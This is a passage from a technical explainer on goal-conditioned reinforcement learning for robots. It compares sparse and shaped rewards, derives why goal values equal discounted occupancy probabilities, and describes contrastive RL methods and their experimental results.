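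In many benchmarks, a time limit is part of the task, so changing it changes what the agent should do. In the minimum-time version, an episode continues through resets until the agent reaches the goal, and the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step, including those a reset takes. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and a reset takes 20. An agent that times out three times and then reaches the goal after 25 more steps gets a return of −(3 × 120 + 25) = −385. Vasan and colleagues concluded that designers should treat the time limit as a setting of the learning system and tune it so that the agent reaches the goal more often.

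They used this approach on four real robots that learned from camera images:

| Robot | Task | Time limit | Average hits in 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, a seven-joint arm | Bring the camera on its wrist close to a bean bag | 3 s | 12.6 |
| | | 6 s | 13.0 |
| | | 30 s | 7.8 |
| UR5, an industrial arm | Move the fingertip to a red shape on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 |
| Create, a mobile robot | Drive up to a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 |
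| Vector, a small mobile robot | Find its charger and face it | 30 s | 11 |

Counting the hits took between 13 and 33 minutes per robot. All four robots then learned their tasks from scratch, in five runs each. Training took roughly one to four and a half hours of movement, excluding resets and battery charging. Because Vasan and colleagues chose time limits that met their threshold, these runs give little information about robots that fall short of it.

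On the two arms, they also trained agents with an existing shaped reward, which counts the target-coloured pixels in the camera image and weights those near the centre more heavily. The minimum-time policies were slightly faster than these agents and stayed on the target longer, but the gain in speed was much smaller than in simulation.

### When accidental successes are too rare

Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, disputed that sparse rewards are superior. They used PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, to train simulated arms to reach a target anywhere in their range of movement, to within 1 cm, and to stay there without hitting themselves. PPO failed when the reward was 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. A random policy had a 0.006 per cent chance of reaching the target, so the agent needed two million steps on average to get its first reward.

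A shaped reward proportional to exp(−20d), where d is the distance to the target in metres, solved the problem. This reward falls to 37 per cent of its maximum at 5 cm and to 2 per cent at 20 cm. The best agent reached the target in 96.1 per cent of test episodes with one type of arm and 98.8 per cent with another.

These results conflict less with those of Vasan and colleagues than they seem to. Ten hits in 20,000 steps is one every 2,000, and Weihing and Eivazi's task produced hits a thousand times less often, so by the rule of thumb, a sparse reward should fail there. Weihing and Eivazi also could not have added HER without changing the algorithm, because PPO is on-policy.

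The success of such a simple distance reward also fits the earlier contrast between bit-flipping and pushing. In a reaching task, the agent directly controls the thing whose distance is measured, so almost every arm movement changes the reward. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) reports a similar result on two reaching tasks with a simulated Jaco arm. When trained on the sparse reward, an older method did much worse than the paper's new one. Training the older method on negative distance instead shrank the gap by a factor of 3.6, even though it was still scored on the original task.

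Weihing and Eivazi also tried to make the arm move more smoothly by penalising acceleration. With a large penalty, the agent learned to crash immediately, because a collision ended the episode and stopped the penalties. When they put an obstacle in the workspace, the exponential reward was no longer the best choice. A bonus for reaching the target plus a linear distance term led to slightly slower learning but slightly fewer collisions than the exponential reward.

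Accidental success is even rarer in manipulation tasks. *Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu et al., 2026) trained PPO agents on four simulated tasks, such as placing a banana on top of a cracker box, and changed only the reward between runs. The shaped reward increased in stages as the agent approached, grasped, lifted, carried and released the object. The sparse reward was 1 if the task was complete at the last step of the episode and 0 otherwise. After three million steps, the agents with the shaped reward could reach all four objects and lifted the banana in 119 of 128 trials, but they never completed a task. The agents with the sparse reward didn't learn to reach the objects.

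The agents trained on sparse rewards failed even though 40 per cent of their training episodes started partway through the task and 10 per cent started with the object already above its goal. Popov and colleagues' agent had learned from a sparse reward with comparable help, but its starting points were spread along a competent controller's whole path. Chopra and colleagues' reward was also unusually strict, since an agent that placed the banana correctly and then knocked it off would have received no reward. Neither kind of agent finished the task, so the result shows which reward produces earlier progress, not which produces better final behaviour.

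An agent can also get early guidance from outside the reward. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that PPO can learn a manipulation task with a shaped reward but fail with a sparse one. Adding a teacher policy, which helps the agent complete some episodes early on, improved results on all six sparse-reward tasks. In *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025), PPO also failed with the sparse task reward alone. When it was also rewarded for following the movements predicted by a model of human motion, it matched an agent trained with a carefully engineered reward. This is still a form of shaping, but the guidance comes from recorded human behaviour, and the only number to choose is the weight of the task reward, which stayed the same across tasks.

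The ten-hit rule doesn't hold for every learning algorithm. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) tested contrastive RL, which needs no reward signal. It uses recorded attempts to learn which states tend to follow which actions. They tested it on a maze and three manipulation tasks: putting a block in a bin, a lid on a box and a peg in a hole. On each manipulation task, a random policy had no success in 75 million steps. The contrastive agents first succeeded after about 3,000 to 16,000 attempts on average, depending on the task, and went on to solve the manipulation tasks in every training run.

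Liu and colleagues trained SAC on the same tasks with a sparse reward, a sparse reward plus HER, and a shaped reward. In all three cases it rarely reached the goal. With the shaped reward, the agent's reward rose during training but its success rate hardly did, so the agent was learning to collect the shaped reward without finishing the task. The comparison puts HER at a disadvantage because every attempt pursued the same difficult goal, and Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that HER learns faster when goals vary. Liu and colleagues say they don't yet understand why their own method explores so well.

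### Rewards written by language models

One argument against shaping is the labour it takes, which language models may reduce. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several systems in which a language model writes the reward as code. One of them, Eureka, generates several candidate rewards, trains agents on them, scores the results and has the model improve the best candidate. According to the survey, Eureka designed rewards about as well as human experts and solved dexterous manipulation tasks that agents trained on hand-written rewards had failed to solve. Another system, Text2Reward, writes a shaped reward from a description of the environment and revises it using people's feedback on the trained agent's behaviour.

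These systems still need a way to tell which candidate is best. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) presents a related method, ROSKA, which trains the agent with a shaped reward but defines success by the sparse reward, using its average during training as a key measure of performance. An automatic search therefore still needs a correct goal predicate. If the predicate is wrong, the search will select shaping terms that help the agent satisfy the wrong test.

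The search also takes a lot of computation. In the ROSKA experiments, a language model wrote six rewards in each of five rounds for every robot task, and each reward went through twelve policy evaluations, for a total of 360 per task. Vasan and colleagues objected to the amount of computation that automated reward design requires. They also cited Booth and colleagues, who found that designers who tune a reward by trial and error can end up with one that suits only the algorithm they tuned it on. An automatic search that tests every candidate with the same algorithm seems open to the same problem.

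A language model can also evaluate behaviour directly. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), users described the behaviour they wanted or gave a few examples of it. During training, GPT-3 compared the agent's behaviour with this prompt, and its evaluation became the reward. On three tasks, these agents matched the users' objectives better than agents trained with rewards learned through supervised learning. The language model acts more like a goal predicate than a set of shaping terms, which could help when nobody can write the test for success as code.

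### When each kind of reward has won

Sparse rewards have led to better final behaviour when the agent had a steady supply of successes and enough time to learn from them. The successes came from relabelling in the HER experiments, and from chance and well-chosen resets in the work of Vasan and colleagues. The shaped rewards in both cases were simple, based on distances or pixel counts, and a better-designed one might have done as well as the sparse reward or better.

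Shaped rewards have outperformed sparse ones when training was short, and when accidental successes were very rare and the learner was on-policy, so it could not use relabelled attempts. A plain distance term was enough for reaching tasks, where the agent directly controls the measured distance. For tasks that involved moving an object, the shaped rewards that worked had separate terms for stages such as reaching and grasping, so the designer had to know those stages.

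Andrychowicz and colleagues, Vasan and colleagues, Weihing and Eivazi, and Chopra and colleagues all compared a sparse reward with a shaped reward that replaced it. None of them tested the obvious alternative of keeping the sparse reward and adding a potential-based term, which would have left the best policy unchanged and might have made learning faster.

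## Why does the value of a goal equal a discounted probability of being there?

After training with HER, the Q-function for the pick-and-place task might give an action a value of −20, which can be compared with the values of other actions. If the reward depends only on the goal predicate, any such value can also be converted into a probability, and −20 becomes 0.6. This is the probability that the box is at its target at a random future moment, which can differ a lot from the probability that it ever gets there.

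### Discounted occupancy

Suppose for now that there are finitely many states and that the goal g is one of them. The agent is in state s, takes action a and then follows a fixed policy. Call the state that the action leads to step 0, the one after it step 1, and so on, and let p_t be the chance that the agent is at the goal at step t. The *discounted occupancy* of the goal is

occupancy = (1 − γ) · (p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …)

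With γ = 0.98, the weights on p₀, p₁ and p₂ are 0.02, 0.0196 and about 0.0192. The weights over all steps add up to 1, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). The occupancy is therefore an average of the chances p_t that gives nearer steps more weight. It is 1 for an agent that is always at the goal and 0 for one that never is. An agent that arrives at step 10 and stays there has an occupancy of 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

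Papers number the steps differently. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) counts the state after the action as step 1 and discounts step t by γ^(t−1), which gives the same quantity. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) also starts at step 1 but discounts by γ^t, so its weights add up to γ instead of 1. This makes every occupancy 2 per cent smaller at γ = 0.98 but doesn't change the ranking of actions.

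The idea goes back to Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan wanted a description of states that would help an agent generalise, and argued that two states are alike if similar states tend to follow them. Map coordinates can mislead because, as *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) points out, two places on opposite sides of a barrier can have similar coordinates and very different values. Dayan's *successor representation* instead describes a state by the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state. Multiplying these numbers by 1 − γ gives the discounted occupancies, a normalisation still used in, for example, *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026).

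An agent with a successor representation can calculate the value of an action for any reward that depends on the state. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) calculates this value by multiplying the expected discounted visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results. If only the goal state has a reward, the sum has a single term.

### From rewards to probabilities

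Let the reward be 1 − γ whenever an action leads to the goal and 0 otherwise, and let r_t be the reward for being at step t. Then

Q(s, a, g) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

= E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

= (1 − γ)p₀ + γ(1 − γ)p₁ + γ²(1 − γ)p₂ + …

The first line is the definition of the Q-function. The second holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The third holds because r_t is 1 − γ with probability p_t and 0 otherwise, so its average is (1 − γ)p_t. The last line is the discounted occupancy.

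Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, state this result as their Proposition 1. Their reward is slightly different. It pays the agent 1 − γ times the chance that its action will lead to the goal, whether or not it then does. On average the two rewards are equal, so the Q-values are the same. (The published proof drops a factor of γ when it renumbers the steps, but the identity is exact if step 0 is the state after the action.)

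The derivation doesn't assume that the policy is good, so the identity holds for an untrained policy as well as a trained one. It does require that the reward depend only on being at the goal. A penalty for using energy, for example, would add a term that can't be interpreted as a probability of being there.

Eysenbach and Zhang's group concluded from the identity that any method for estimating probabilities can also estimate this Q-function. An agent can therefore learn the value of a goal by predicting where its actions lead, as contrastive RL does with a classifier.

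### A clock that stops at random

The discounted occupancy is the probability that the agent is at the goal when a random clock stops. At each step it reaches, starting with step 0, the clock stops with probability 1 − γ. To stop at step t, it must first keep running through the t earlier steps, so it stops there with probability γ^t(1 − γ), which is the weight on p_t in the occupancy.

Eysenbach and colleagues' 2020 paper describes it as the chance that an episode would end at the goal if the episode were cut off at a random step drawn in this way. The cut-off is hypothetical, and the real task continues.

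With γ = 0.98, the clock has a 2 per cent chance of stopping at each step. On average, it runs for 50 steps, counting the action the agent has just chosen as the first. This average is often called the horizon, but individual runs vary widely. About half stop within 35 steps, and about 13 per cent last more than 100. Raising γ to 0.99 doubles the average to 100 steps.

The clock also explains why the occupancy satisfies a Bellman equation:

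occupancy from (s, a) = (1 − γ)p₀ + γ · E[occupancy from (s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the state at step 0 and a′ is the action the policy takes there. With probability 1 − γ the clock stops at once, and the agent succeeds if s′ is the goal. With probability γ the clock keeps running, and because its chance of stopping is the same at every step, the agent faces the same problem again from s′. Zheng and colleagues credit this recursion to Dayan. It lets an agent learn occupancies from single recorded steps, as in ordinary Q-learning.

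### Converting HER's values

Adding 1 to HER's −1/0 reward at every step raises every value by 1/(1 − γ). The raised value is the occupancy divided by 1 − γ, so

occupancy = 1 + (1 − γ) · value

At γ = 0.98 the conversion works out as follows:

| Value under the −1/0 reward | Discounted occupancy | A certain outcome with this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At the goal from step 0 onwards |
| −9.1 | 0.82 | Arrives at step 10 and stays |
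| −20 | 0.6 | Arrives at about step 25 and stays |
| −31.8 | 0.36 | Arrives at step 50 and stays |
| −50 | 0 | Never arrives |

The conversion works only if the learner doesn't treat the end of an episode as the end of the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues report in their appendix that they used γ = 0.98 for every step, including the last step of each episode. Their Q-function therefore estimates the return as if the episode continued forever, even though each one lasted 50 steps. They also clipped its training targets to the range from −50 to 0, which corresponds to probabilities between 0 and 1.

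If a programmer had instead told the learner that no rewards follow the last step, the last action of a failed attempt would have a value of −1, which the formula would convert to a probability of 0.98. The conversion would also be slightly off for the 2017 pushing task, because that task penalises overlapping objects.

Occupancy depends on both how quickly and how reliably an agent reaches the goal, so even a correct value of 0.6 does not predict the success rate. An agent that always reaches the goal at step 25 and stays there would pass every test at the end of a 50-step attempt. An agent that has a 60 per cent chance of being at the goal from step 0 onwards, and otherwise never reaches it, has the same occupancy.

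### Three meanings of "the probability of reaching the goal"

Authors use this phrase for at least three quantities:

- **Ever arriving.** This is the chance that the arrival time T is finite, however large it may be.
- **Arriving by the time the clock stops.** The clock is still running at step T with probability γ^T, so this chance is E[γ^T], the average of γ^T over possible arrival times. An attempt that never arrives contributes 0.
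- **Being there when the clock stops.** This is the discounted occupancy.

Here T counts from step 0, so it is 0 if the action itself reaches the goal. The three quantities can differ greatly for the same behaviour, as these examples with γ = 0.98 show:

| Behaviour | Ever arrives | Arrives by the time the clock stops | There when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at step 10 and stays | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
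| Arrives at step 10 and comes back every 10 steps | 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Passes through at step 10 and never returns | 1 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Half the time arrives at step 10 and stays, otherwise never arrives | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The agent in the third row always reaches the goal, but its occupancy is much lower than that of the agent in the last row, which misses the goal half the time. Eysenbach and Zhang's group described their objective as going to the goal and staying there, and an agent that only passes through scores poorly on that objective.

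For a single goal state and a fixed policy, a lemma by Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, connects the last two quantities:

occupancy of g = E[γ^T] × occupancy of g when starting from g

To be at the goal when the clock stops, the agent must have arrived by then, which has probability E[γ^T]. If it arrives in time, the remaining time has the same distribution as at the start, and the agent's future depends only on its current state, so its chance of being at the goal when the clock stops is the same as if it had started there. The overall probability is E[γ^T] multiplied by this chance. The chance is 1 if the agent stays for good, and 1 − γ, or 0.02 when γ = 0.98, if it leaves after one step and never returns.

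The bit-flipping task falls between these extremes. Every action flips a bit, so an agent at the target string has to leave it at the next step. At best, it can flip the same bit back and forth and be at the goal every second step. Its occupancy starting from the goal is then 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.505. If the task doesn't end on arrival, even a perfect agent at the goal has a value of about −24.7 under the −1/0 reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a bit-flipping attempt as a success if the agent produced the target string at any step, whereas the robot tasks required the object to be at the target at the end.

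If an episode does end on arrival, the agent can't lose anything by leaving the goal afterwards, and the conversion formula gives E[γ^T] instead of the occupancy. In the 2020 paper, Eysenbach and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for arriving, end the episode there, and equate the resulting Q-value with the occupancy divided by 1 − γ. This is correct only for a policy that would have left the goal at once and never come back. A variant of Dayan's representation, which *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) describes as the first-occupancy representation, distinguishes E[γ^T] from the occupancy by counting only the first visit to each state.

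Myers and colleagues used their lemma to define a distance between states. Dividing the goal's occupancy from the starting state by its occupancy from the goal itself gives E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps taken to reach the goal. The distance is the negative logarithm of this expectation, which is proportional to T when the arrival time is certain. They proved that the smallest such distance over all policies satisfies the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random, so the distances to and from a waypoint never add up to less than the direct distance to the goal.

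### Goals that many states satisfy

For a single goal state, maximising E[γ^T] differs little from maximising the occupancy. A policy that maximises E[γ^T] from every state also returns the agent to the goal as quickly as possible if something knocks it off, so it maximises the occupancy too.

But most robot goals are sets of states. A goal that specifies only a puck's position is satisfied at any velocity, and a tolerance allows nearby positions too. The lemma then no longer applies, because the agent can enter the set in different states, and how long it stays may depend on which one.

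Suppose that a gentle hit brings the puck into the target circle at step 20, where it stops. A hard hit brings it there at step 5, but it slides out again after three steps. The two hits compare as follows:

| Hit | Arrives by the time the clock stops | There when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hard | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The hard hit gives a higher E[γ^T] and the gentle hit gives a higher occupancy, so which one the robot learns depends on whether the program ends the episode on arrival.

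### Probabilities and densities

In continuous spaces, the chance of hitting an exact point is usually zero. If the policy or the physics is at all random, a box will almost never stop at exactly the requested coordinates. Eysenbach and colleagues showed in the 2020 paper that the Q-function for an exact-match reward is then zero for every action, so it can't guide the agent.

A tolerance solves this problem, but a small one makes success very rare. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, point out that with noise in n dimensions, the chance of landing within a distance ε of the goal shrinks like ε^n. A tolerance ten times smaller makes success about a hundred times rarer in two dimensions and a million times rarer in six. In their experiments, a goal-conditioned learner without relabelling could no longer learn in six dimensions. The problem need not arise if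 every action has a certain outcome, since an agent may then be able to reach a point exactly.

The alternative is to divide the probability by the volume of the tolerance region and let the region shrink, which gives a probability *density*. A density can exceed 1. Suppose that when the clock stops, the box is equally likely to be anywhere in a square with sides of 30 cm. The density is then 1 divided by 0.09 square metres, which is about 11 per square metre, or 0.0011 per square centimetre. Multiplying the density by an area gives a probability. A circle with a radius of 7 cm covers about 0.0154 square metres, so the box has about a 17 per cent chance of being within 7 cm of a mark near the middle of the square.

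The identity between value and occupancy also holds for densities if the reward is a density too, as in Eysenbach and Zhang's definition. Blier and Ollivier note that a density still ranks actions correctly for a fixed goal, which is all an agent needs to choose between them. To judge whether the agent is likely to succeed, an engineer also has to choose a tolerance and integrate the density over the region it allows.

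If the episode ends on arrival, a learner that uses relabelled goals and a reward of 1 for an exact match learns Q-values between 0 and 1. Eysenbach and colleagues observed in the 2020 paper that these values can't be the expected reward, which is zero, or a density, which has no upper limit, and concluded that it was unclear what such a learner optimises. This objection applies less to the 2017 robot experiments, where a goal counted as reached within a tolerance of several centimetres and the correct Q-values were well defined.

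## How does contrastive learning estimate that probability?

Contrastive RL estimates the discounted occupancy of a goal by training a classifier on recorded attempts. The classifier takes a state, an action and a second state, and learns to predict whether the second state came later in the same attempt or was picked at random. Eysenbach and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, showed that an ideal classifier ranks actions for a goal in the same order as a Q-function. The agent learns without a reward signal, and the designer needs a goal predicate only to measure success.

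### The algorithm

The replay buffer keeps whole attempts, because the learner has to look up what happened later in each one. One neural network, φ, turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers. A second network, ψ, turns a possible future state into another list of 64 numbers. The *critic* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a score:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

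Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a state s from the buffer, along with the action a that the agent took there.
2. Draw a random delay, using the clock that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. Take the state that the same attempt reached after this delay. This is the positive example, s⁺.
3. Take future states that belong to other state-action pairs, mostly from other attempts. These are the negative examples, s⁻.
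4. Adjust both networks so that the critic gives the positive example a higher score and the negative examples lower ones.
5. Draw a state and an unrelated goal from the buffer, let the policy pick an action, and adjust the policy so that the critic's score for this action and goal goes up.
6. Run the policy towards the goals it has to learn, and add the new attempts to the buffer.

For one positive and one negative example, step 4 maximises

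log σ(f(s, a, s⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, s⁻)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a score into a probability. In practice, the program draws 256 state-action pairs at a time and scores each of them against all 256 future states. This gives 256 positive examples and 65,280 negative ones, at little extra cost because each network runs only once per item.

Step 2 resembles the "future" strategy of HER, which also takes goals from later in the same attempt. HER chooses among all later states with equal probability, then computes rewards and trains a Q-function with the Bellman equation. In contrastive RL, the random delay provides the discounting, and the classifier replaces both the rewards and the Bellman equation. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore suggested that relabelling can be seen as a complete learning algorithm rather than an addition to one.

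The choice of goals in step 5 has a large effect. Random goals worked best. Goals that the same attempt later reached worked consistently badly, perhaps because the policy then practised only easy ones.

### What the score means

Take one state-action pair and one possible future state g. The state g appears as a positive example with probability p(g | s, a), which is its discounted occupancy. It appears as a negative example with probability p(g), its share of all the future states drawn from the buffer. If the two kinds of example are equally common, the best possible estimate that g is a positive example is

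p(g | s, a) / (p(g | s, a) + p(g))

Setting this equal to σ(f) and solving for f gives the ideal score:

f\*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

(With 255 negatives for each positive, every ideal score is lower by log 255, or about 5.5. This doesn't change any ranking.)

The occupancy equals the Q-value, as derived earlier, and p(g) doesn't depend on the action. For a given goal, the action with the highest score is therefore also the one with the highest Q-value. Suppose a robot can push a box to the left or to the right, and the box often ends up at a near mark but seldom at a far one:

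| Goal | p(g) | Push | Occupancy | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near mark | 0.10 | left | 0.20 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Near mark | 0.10 | right | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Far mark | 0.001 | left | 0.002 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Far mark | 0.001 | right | 0.01 | 10 | 2.30 |

Pushing left correctly scores highest for the near mark, and pushing right scores highest for the far one. But pushing left scores 0.69 for both marks, although its occupancy is a hundred times higher for the near one. The highest score in the table is for pushing right when the far mark is the goal, where the occupancy is only 1 per cent. That score is high because the box almost never reaches the far mark otherwise.

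An engineer who knew p(g) could convert a score back into an occupancy, but that occupancy wouldn't be a success rate, because it also depends on how soon the box arrives and how long it stays.

### Whose future does the critic predict?

The buffer holds attempts at many goals, and the critic learns where the agent went on average over all of them. An agent pursuing one particular goal would often have behaved differently.

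Suppose an agent stands between two doors. An agent pursuing goal g can reach it quickly through the left door, for an occupancy of 0.9. But only one in ten of the recorded attempts that went left was aimed at g, and the others never visited it, so the left door's average occupancy is 0.09. The right door leads to a slide that slowly carries every agent to g, for an occupancy of 0.3. The critic therefore scores the right door higher, even though an agent pursuing g should go left.

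Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the policy improves if the learner filters its data first. It keeps a recorded stretch only if the policy was about equally likely to produce it under the original goal and under the goal actually reached. If the ratio of the two probabilities is always within ε of 1, one round of training gives a policy whose return is at least

old return − 2γε / (1 − γ)

for every goal the agent has to learn. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a perfectly trained critic. At γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, the possible loss is 198ε. Returns in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee says nothing unless ε is below about 0.005.

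The main experiments omit the filter because it sometimes made performance worse, presumably by discarding too much data. They also reuse old attempts as heavily as off-policy algorithms do, although the critic's estimates apply only to the policies that gathered the data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the method used in these experiments.

### Results on simulated robots

Eysenbach and colleagues compared contrastive RL with three other methods: HER with a newer off-policy learner, imitation of relabelled attempts, and a model that directly predicts the distribution of future states. They averaged each result over five training runs. In most tasks, a simulated arm had to move its gripper or an object to within 5 cm of a target.

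When the agents received exact positions, most methods learned to move the gripper to a point in the air. Contrastive RL did best on two pushing tasks and was the only method to solve the hardest task, moving a block from one bin to another. It used no demonstrations or shaped reward.

The predictive model did best at steering a four-legged robot through a U-shaped maze, where the goal was only a pair of coordinates. A distribution over two numbers is fairly easy to learn. In a separate pushing task, the researchers varied how many numbers the goal specified, from one to seven, and contrastive RL outperformed the predictive model once there were four. Its classifier doesn't have to model the full distribution, which gets harder as goals become more detailed.

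The difference was larger when agents learned from camera images. None of the other methods made any progress on pushing with the second of the two robot arms or on the bin task, while contrastive RL succeeded in up to half of the attempts. In another experiment in the paper, contrastive RL reached a 75 per cent success rate on that pushing task, and about 35 per cent when the camera moved with the gripper and the puck was out of view at first.

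These policies could still be fragile. On the other arm's pushing task, an image-based policy succeeded in 78 per cent of trials. Its success rate fell to 73 per cent when the object was a different colour, and to zero when the table was a different colour.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

The AntMaze benchmark tests whether a method can learn from recorded data alone. The four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and the learner can't try anything out during training. Eysenbach and colleagues added an imitation term to step 5, which keeps the policy close to actions in the recordings. They also trained several critics and used the lowest score. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows, with IQL standing for an offline method that uses the Bellman equation and no relabelling:

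| Maze and data set | Imitation of relabelled attempts | Contrastive RL, five critics | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 65.4 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 60.9 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Medium, play | 58.1 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 67.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| Large, play | 32.4 | 48.6 | 39.6 |
| Large, diverse | 36.9 | 54.1 | 47.5 |

IQL did best on the simplest maze and contrastive RL did best on the other five. Contrastive RL led by 7 to 9 points on the large mazes, but its lead on the medium ones was within the variation between training runs. IQL's figures come from earlier work. IQL also doesn't relabel goals, so we can't tell from this comparison whether relabelling or the contrastive loss made the difference. Imitation of relabelled attempts is a closer comparison, and contrastive RL beat it on every maze, usually by about 15 points.

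### Recursive classification

Contrastive RL needs a record of a whole attempt to determine what followed an action. An earlier classifier, introduced in 2020 by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, learns from single steps instead. They called it both "C-learning" and "recursive classification". The second name is less ambiguous, because Naderian and colleagues also used "C-learning" for an unrelated method, which estimates the probability of reaching a goal within a chosen number of steps.

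Recursive classification takes a recorded step from s to s′ and a random state g, and maximises

(1 − γ) · log σ(f(s, a, s′)) + γw · log σ(f(s, a, g)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g)))

The first term treats the next state as a positive example. The other two terms use the random state g as both a positive and a negative example. The weight w is e^f(s′, a′, g), the classifier's current estimate of how much more likely than average the policy is to reach g from the next state. The action a′ is the one the policy would take in s′ if g were its goal.

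Suppose that γ = 0.98 and the classifier currently estimates that g is four times as likely as average from s′. Then g counts 3.92 times as a positive example and once as a negative one, so the best estimate for σ(f) is 3.92/4.92, or about 0.80. This means that g is 3.92 times as likely as average from s, which is the ratio from s′ multiplied by γ. This relation is the Bellman equation for occupancies with both sides divided by p(g).

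Because a′ comes from the policy for reaching g, recursive classification predicts what that policy would do. In the two-door example, it could learn that going left is better. However, the classifier learns partly from its own estimates, which may be wrong.

In experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues, recursive classification beat the basic version of contrastive RL on three tasks and did worse on others. A method that added the two losses together was consistently among the best. The theoretical advantage of predicting the right policy therefore didn't always lead to better results.

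### Combining pieces of different attempts

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues developed another method that learns from single steps, contrastive difference predictive coding. It replaces the yes/no question with a multiple-choice one. The critic gets a state, an action and N possible future states, and has to pick the one that really followed. The loss is based on

log [ e^f(s, a, s⁺) / (sum of e^f(s, a, sᵢ) over all N states) ]

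If the scores for pushing left rise by 5 for every possible future state, the answers to all the multiple-choice questions stay the same, but pushing left would then look better than pushing right for every goal. Zheng and colleagues cancel any such constant by comparing the goal's score with the scores of random states for the same action. An earlier multiple-choice version of contrastive RL added a penalty to keep the constant small.

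As in recursive classification, the next state counts as a positive example with weight 1 − γ, and the critic's own predictions from that state supply the rest. The critic also takes the policy's goal as a separate input, so it doesn't average over policies with different goals.

Learning from single steps lets the agent combine attempts. Suppose one recording leads from A through a junction to B, and another leads from C through the same junction to D. No recording leads from A to D, so contrastive RL never uses D as a positive example for A. A method that learns from single steps can link A to D through the junction. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a small grid, and their method found routes between starts and goals that no single recording connected, while contrastive RL did not.

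They also built data sets in which 95 per cent of the recordings took a long path to the goal and 5 per cent took a short one. Their method found the short path, but contrastive RL did not, as one would expect when the critic predicts average behaviour.

On the same grid, they measured how much data each method needed to estimate occupancies accurately. With about 6,500 recorded steps, their method was as accurate as contrastive RL with 10 million. It needed 77,000 steps to match recursive classification with 10 million, and 520,000 to match a table of Dayan's successor representation with 10 million. These ratios apply to predicting the movements of a random agent on a grid, and the gains on robot tasks were much smaller.

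On the harder simulated-arm tasks, lifting and sliding, the new method's median success rate was about twice that of the strongest rival. It was also the only method with more than a negligible success rate when learning these tasks from images, although that rate was still low. On AntMaze it beat contrastive RL on five of the six data sets, for example by 86.8 per cent to 72.6 on one medium maze, but IQL still had the best result on the simplest maze. The new method is more complicated than contrastive RL and has more settings to tune.

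### Training on a single hard goal

Contrastive RL originally collected data by pursuing goals of varying difficulty, which a person had to choose. Liu and colleagues changed only the data collection, so that every attempt pursues the one hard goal the user cares about. Step 5 still trains the policy on random goals from the buffer.

On the maze and the three manipulation tasks described earlier, agents that practised only on the hard goal succeeded considerably more often than agents that practised on a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found the opposite with HER, which learned faster when goals varied. The success of practising only on the hard goal is surprising because that goal never appears as a positive example until the agent first reaches it, so its scores until then are guesses based on other states. There also seems to be nothing to make the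 agent explore.

The first success took thousands of attempts. Before that, the agents learned to move the gripper, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. They also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as flipping the lid over. Liu and colleagues divided the workspace into cells and counted how many the object had visited. The count grew more slowly once the agents succeeded regularly, so exploration declined without a preset schedule.

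Liu and colleagues ran several experiments to find out why this happens. Training the policy only on the one goal that counted made performance worse, which suggests that the networks were not simply specialising in that goal. When they replaced the critic's two separate networks with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together, exploration on one hard goal stopped working well. This suggests that exploration is guided by how the separate networks generalise to an unreached goal, but Liu and colleagues could not say how.

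They also gave an agent an unreachable goal in a maze. The agent seemed to head for the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. So a hard goal can produce useful exploration, but it doesn't make the agent search everywhere.

The method still needs somebody to supply the goal. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) let the agent choose its own goals during training, favouring states it has rarely visited. After training, a separate network infers the demonstrator's goal from one demonstration, and the policy tries to reach it. They report that this outperformed earlier methods for imitating a single demonstration, on goal-reaching tasks and on standard control tasks with other rewards.

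### Contrastive learning in a large robot model

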